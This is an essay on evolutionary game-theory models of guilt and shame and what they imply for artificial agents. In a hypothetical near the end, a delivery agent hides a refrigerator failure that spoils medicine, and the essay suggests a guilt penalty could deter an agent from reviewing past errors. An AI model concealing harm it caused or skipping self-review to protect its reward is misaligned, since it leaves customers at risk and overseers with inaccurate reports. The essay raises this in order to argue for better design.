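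The brain scans distinguish guilt from shame less clearly. Activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, which is involved in self-control, was more closely related to compensation driven by shame than by guilt, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). *Two Sides of the Same Coin in Female Borderline Personality Disorder* (2024) summarises earlier scanning studies that associate guilt with the temporoparietal junction, which helps people understand others, and shame with part of the lateral prefrontal cortex. The anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex are active in both. A modeller who records only how much the offender gives up could be describing either guilt or shame.

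### When guilt does harm

In *Guilt by association?*, Deem and Ramsey (2016) criticize evolutionary accounts of guilt for paying too little attention to the large literature on how it harms the people who feel it. In *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Guilt*, published in Emotion Researcher, they mention psychological suffering and social withdrawal, and point out that confessing puts the offender at other people's mercy. Nelissen and Zeelenberg likewise think self-punishment may contribute to some kinds of mental illness.

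Psychologists disagree about how much of this harm is due to guilt. Zhu and colleagues cite studies that link shame to anxiety, depression and eating disorders but find that guilt is usually unrelated to these problems, or even associated with fewer of them. Psychologists may disagree partly because some use "guilt" to mean regret over one act and others use it to mean constant self-blame. Most of the evidence is also correlational, so it doesn't show whether guilt causes depression or depression causes guilt.

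Withdrawal is particularly hard to fit into the models because their agents can't leave a match. If a DGC agent avoided its partner for three rounds after defecting, each would lose the 3 points it could have earned by cooperating. That loss is nearly three times a γ of 1.1. Guilt that makes people withdraw can therefore damage the cooperation it is supposed to repair.

People also feel guilty about things they haven't done. Julle-Danière and colleagues made up the feedback that blamed one player for the pair's failure, yet the blamed players reported feeling guiltier and gave away most of the money. Zhu and colleagues' participants paid compensation to a receiver who didn't exist. In the evolutionary models, an agent loses γ only after it has defected, so nobody can gain by falsely accusing it.

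## Is a fitness cost guilt?

People can feel guilty about harm they didn't cause, because guilt depends on what they believe about their own conduct. A model can subtract a number from an agent's fitness without giving the agent any beliefs. Whether the evolutionary models are about guilt therefore depends on which parts of guilt they include and whether the missing parts would change the results.

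### What guilt contains

Most accounts of guilt include four parts: a judgement that one has done wrong, a painful feeling about the act, a sense that one deserves punishment, and an urge to repair the damage. These accounts differ on which part matters most.

Cimpeanu and colleagues summarise the philosopher Richard Joyce as holding that guilt includes the thought that one has transgressed, although survivor guilt is an exception. Guilt is about an act, so a person feels guilty for having told a lie but ashamed of being a liar. *Empathy and the Evolutionary Emergence of Guilt* (Ramsey and Deem, 2022) adds that Joyce sees guilt as a system of internal self-punishment, closely tied to the judgement that certain acts deserve punishment. Someone who thinks her own lie deserves punishment should presumably think the same about other people's lies.

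The psychologist Michael Tomasello sees guilt as a judgement about an earlier judgement. In Cimpeanu and colleagues' summary, the guilty person thought the act was right at the time but now sees it as wrong, as her group would. She shows her guilt partly to side with the people who condemn her. Tomasello accepts that this display can be strategic, since it may head off punishment, but he thinks guilt also has a normative force, meaning that she ought not to have done it whether or not anyone punishes her. Taken strictly, his definition excludes a thief who knew all along that stealing was wrong, so Joyce's account covers more cases.

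The table compares the four parts with the 2017 model of Pereira and colleagues.

| Part of guilt | Closest feature of the model | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgement of wrongdoing** | The counter g rises when the agent defects | Any assessment of the act |
| **Painful feeling about the act** | The agent loses γ | The feeling |
| **Sense of deserving punishment** | None | All of it |
| **Urge to repair** | The agent switches to cooperation | Compensation for the victim |

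The threshold G doesn't correspond to any of the four. It is more like a measure of how thick-skinned the agent is.

The variable g counts an agent's defections, which the modellers decided were wrong. Pereira and colleagues write that g rises after an action the agent considers wrong, but the agents don't judge their actions. Nor does g count intentions, although the paper quotes Kant's remark that in ethics, unlike in law, a man is guilty if he only thinks of violating somebody's rights.

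Switching to cooperation also doesn't repair the earlier harm. In the running example, a cooperator totals 8 over ten rounds with a DGC agent, which defects once and cooperates from then on, compared with 10 with a partner that cooperates throughout. The DGC agent never makes up those 2 points.

### Two oddities in the reformed defector

DGC agents also don't behave like people who have concluded that defection is wrong. They defect on every new partner, even though they reformed after defecting on the last one. If a man cheated each new acquaintance once and then apologised, few people would believe he regretted cheating.

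Rosenstock and O'Connor's 2018 model avoids this problem because its guilt-prone players intend to cooperate and only defect by accident. But accidents are a poor fit for guilt too. In *Guilt for Non-Humans*, Pereira, Han and colleagues argue that people need to distinguish intended harms from accidents because they should discount the unintended ones. Neither model therefore includes the ordinary case where someone does wrong on purpose, comes to see that it was wrong, and doesn't do it again to the next person.

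The social guilt rule, which excuses defection against an unrepentant defector, is a sensible strategy but also a strange account of wrongdoing. In Tomasello's terms, it has strategic force but not normative force. Under this rule, whether an agent did wrong in the first round would depend on whether its victim felt remorse afterwards. Yet most people think it is wrong to steal from a thief, even an unrepentant one.

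### Why a model might leave the feeling out

O'Connor has a good reply to such complaints. Games represent players, strategies and payoffs, so they can't represent emotions directly. But selection acts on behaviour, so a modeller can study what guilt makes people do and ask when that is advantageous. The model doesn't need to include the feeling of guilt, just as a model of how fear protects animals only needs to include their running away.

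In one of O'Connor's examples, two people have agreed to build a dike. Each gets 3 if both work, anyone who lazes around gets 2, and someone who works alone gets 0. If guilt leads someone to work instead of lazing around, she gains 1 if her partner also works and loses 2 if he doesn't. Guilt can therefore benefit people in groups that already cooperate to some extent, and can make their cooperation more stable.

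The reasoning is sound because O'Connor concludes only that guilt can benefit the individual under certain circumstances. But the dike builder would gain just as much if she worked because she feared gossip or enjoyed the company, so the example supports this conclusion about guilt only to the extent that guilt, rather than some other motive, gets people to work.

A modeller who studies only the helpful behaviours may also overestimate how strongly selection favours guilt, because that depends on guilt's harms too.

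### The case for empathy

Ramsey and Deem start from that harm. They review evolutionary accounts by Frank, Joyce and the philosopher Scott James, and find that all three concentrate on anticipated guilt, which stops people from doing wrong. They accept that anticipated guilt has this effect but doubt that it explains why guilt evolved.

Guilt is cognitively demanding and probably appeared late, when sympathy, empathy and fear already kept humans cooperating. Selection would not obviously favour a new and painful emotion just to reinforce them. Guilt also leads people to confess and accept punishment. Ramsey and Deem argue that this could be advantageous only if others tended to forgive, and the earlier accounts don't explain why they would.

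Ramsey and Deem's explanation is empathy, which they think humans had before they had guilt. It works in a few steps:

1. A wrongdoer shows that she is suffering.
2. People who see this feel some distress themselves.
3. Their distress reduces their anger and makes them want to end the suffering, if only for their own relief.
4. They punish her less and let her back into the group.

Ramsey and Deem don't need the onlookers to care about the wrongdoer, only to find her misery unpleasant. Fakers could exploit this response. Ramsey and Deem mention that psychopaths reoffend at high rates and yet are the most successful at gaining conditional release. They reply that faking would have been harder in a small community where people remembered and discussed each other's conduct, and that confessing and making amends is too great a sacrifice for most fakers.

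The game-theoretic models require the cost of guilt to stay below some ceiling, and Ramsey and Deem also suggest that empathy, which the models leave out, provides that ceiling. This confuses two costs. Empathy would limit what *others* do to a guilty person, such as exploiting or banishing her. But γ is what the guilty agent loses by its own reaction, and its ceiling depends on how much the agent can gain by cooperating afterwards. Empathy does help explain why victims accept a display of guilt, which the models assume without explanation.

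A designer could not rely on empathy between machines. The newer language models that de Melo and colleagues tested responded little to a partner's regretful face, so displays of suffering would probably not make such models more forgiving.

### Guilt or shame?

In *An Evolutionary Account of Guilt?*, the philosopher Charlie Kurth agrees that an account of guilt has to explain what happens after a transgression, but objects that Ramsey and Deem's account would work equally well for shame.

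They draw the usual distinction between guilt, which concerns an act and leads to repair, and shame, which concerns the self. Kurth thinks this distinction relies too heavily on one questionnaire, the Test of Self-Conscious Affect. Its questions about guilt tend to describe helpful reactions, such as making amends, while its questions about shame tend to describe harmful ones, such as avoiding people. Because of this wording, studies that use the test will find that guilt is the more helpful emotion. Studies that use other methods find little difference between guilt and shame in whether people think they broke a moral standard, how responsible they feel, or whether they focus on the act or themselves. Some find that shame does more than guilt to make people helpful.

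Kurth makes a similar point about mock trials, in which jurors tend to give remorseful defendants lighter sentences. Ramsey and Deem count this leniency as a benefit of guilt. But some of the transcripts described the defendant as having downcast eyes and a trembling voice, which sounds more like shame because shame, unlike guilt, has a recognisable expression.

Even if guilt and shame are distinct, empathy may have helped shame first. Kurth cites evidence that shame developed from the submissive displays of subordinate animals and appeared after empathy but before guilt. If people already forgave those who looked ashamed, it is unclear why a second painful emotion with much the same function would have evolved. Kurth suggests that guilt is a product of culture. On this account, gossip and scolding became less effective as people moved from small communities into large societies, and guilt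 helped to compensate by drawing on people's existing readiness to forgive.

Kurth claims only that guilt and shame overlap more than the older research suggested, not that they are the same. Ramsey and Deem are in a weak position to reject the objection, because they use a version of it against Frank. Frank argued that guilt-prone people earn a good reputation. Ramsey and Deem reply that onlookers see only whether someone cooperates and can't tell whether the reason was guilt, sympathy or fear, so reputation would favour any of them.

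### Four readings of γ

The objection applies even more clearly to the evolutionary models, which give the emotion no content. Suppose an agent loses 1.1 after defecting on a cooperator. The loss could represent at least four things, and the table shows what would happen to the loss in each case if the defection stayed secret.

| What the loss represents | Partner sees the defection | Nobody ever finds out |
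|---|---|---|
| **Guilt:** pain at having wronged the partner | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| **Shame:** pain at how others now see the agent | −1.1 | 0 |
| **Fear of reprisal:** strain of expecting retaliation | −1.1 | 0 |
| **Bond:** a deposit that a third party keeps after a defection | −1.1 | 0 |

Only a secret defection separates guilt from the other three, and the successful model has none, because its agents always know what their partners did and whether they took the fitness cost for it. If a modeller relabelled half of a DGC population as ashamed instead of guilty, every payoff would stay the same and selection would not favour either label.

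In the shame row, shame is assumed to need an audience. Pereira and colleagues likewise describe shame as public and dependent on being caught, and guilt as private. Their results fit this distinction awkwardly, because in their simulations the private, non-social version of guilt died out and the version that spread was the one others could see. A private feeling does often lead people to confess publicly, and Pereira and colleagues could say so in reply, but nothing in the model makes the display come from a private feeling.

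The same group's *Guilt for Non-Humans* also blurs guilt with fear. It sets shame aside because shame involves reputation, yet it suggests that guilt evolved as a fear that others would detect the harm. In its account, people believed that spirits knew what they had done even when no human had seen it. Someone who confesses for that reason seems to be afraid of reprisal. The paper also quotes John Rawls, for whom shame is partly disappointment with oneself. On that view, an agent could feel ashamed in secret, and the first two rows of the table would be identical.

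People seem to react to more than their reputation. Dolan (2025), in *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity*, reports that people were more generous when they were aware of the harm their actions could do. The effect appeared to be linked to guilt and not to concern about others' judgement. This is a reason to think that guilt and shame differ in practice, and a modeller could represent the difference by making some defections unobserved. But the finding concerns generosity in people who know the consequences beforehand, so it doesn't show that the fitness cost after a defection is guilt.

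Kurth asks why evolution would add a second emotion, and the 2017 model implies that it shouldn't. An agent that lost 1.1 to shame and another 1.1 to guilt would lose 2.2 per defection, which is above the narrow range in which DGC was the most common strategy.

Kurth's other claim, that guilt probably isn't a biological adaptation, is less of a problem for the models. Even if guilt spread culturally, they can still help show where it would spread, as O'Connor points out about models of this kind.

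So the objection narrows what the models establish without refuting them. They show when an agent benefits from reacting to its own defection in a visible, costly way and then cooperating. Guilt may be such a reaction, but the models give no reason to prefer it to shame or a bond.

### Do designers need only the function?

A designer might reasonably say that if a program stops defecting after it has wronged someone, it makes little difference whether philosophers would call its state guilt, shame or neither. *Guilt for Non-Humans* takes this view, arguing that guilt can be useful in a population without requiring any particular kind of body. The argument is hard to fault within the models' game, because the game has only one kind of wrong and every player can recognise it.

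Outside the game, the function may depend on the missing judgement. Suppose two delivery firms use software agents that carry each other's parcels. Carrying a parcel is cooperation, which costs the carrier 1 and brings the other firm 2. Refusing is defection. One agent carries every parcel for ten rounds. In the sixth round, its van's refrigerator fails during a delivery of medicine. The agent delivers the medicine on time and tells nobody about the failure, and the other firm loses 50.

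The agent has never defected, so its guilt counter g is still 0 and it loses no γ. Social guilt makes no difference, because it also starts with a defection. Yet the counter misses a wrong that surely fits the modellers' own definition. *Guilt for Non-Humans* defines guilt in terms of actual harm done to others through inappropriate action or *inaction*, which would include saying nothing about the refrigerator.

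The designer can add a rule that counts spoiled medicine as a defection. The rule will work the next time a refrigerator fails, but it won't help with harms that nobody listed.

Suppose the agent didn't know that warm medicine spoils and learns this only in the eighth round. This is the situation Tomasello describes, because the agent thought the delivery was right and now has reason to change its mind. An agent that can make this judgement could search its records, find the affected delivery and warn the customer before anyone takes the medicine. An agent with only a counter has recorded the sixth round as cooperation and has no reason to return to it. In this case the judgement is part of the function, because the agent can't repair the harm without it.

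This is a strong argument for building agents that can recognise new kinds of wrong, but it does little to justify γ. Once the agent has recognised the harm and wants to limit it, it will send the warning whether or not it loses 1.1. The deduction may even discourage the agent from reviewing old deliveries, because it loses reward whenever it concludes that it did wrong.

A defender of the functional view can accept all of this and reply that the function includes a better detector. The detector needn't have feelings or think that anyone deserves punishment. It might be a language model that has learned from human writing that people ought to mention a broken refrigerator. This reply seems right to the extent that the detector's judgements are reliable. But the function then includes much more than a counter, a threshold and a deduction, which are all that the evolutionary models tested.

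A sense of deserving punishment is harder to justify on these grounds. It might make an agent more willing to accept a fine or a correction from its owners. A designer who wanted that could train for it directly, without giving the agent a belief about what it deserves.

### If the guilt were felt

The modellers don't claim that their agents feel anything. If an artificial agent did feel its guilt, the evolutionary results would stay the same, because its fitness would still fall by γ, but the ethics would change a great deal. A DGD agent that plays ten rounds against a cooperator loses γ fitness ten times and never starts cooperating. If such agents felt their guilt, a designer who ran a million of these matches would cause ten million episodes of suffering.

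Kaplow and Shavell argue for using human guilt sparingly because it is unpleasant to feel. Their argument would then apply to machines too. A designer who could get the same behaviour from a bond, or from a penalty the machine doesn't feel, would have a moral reason to use that instead.
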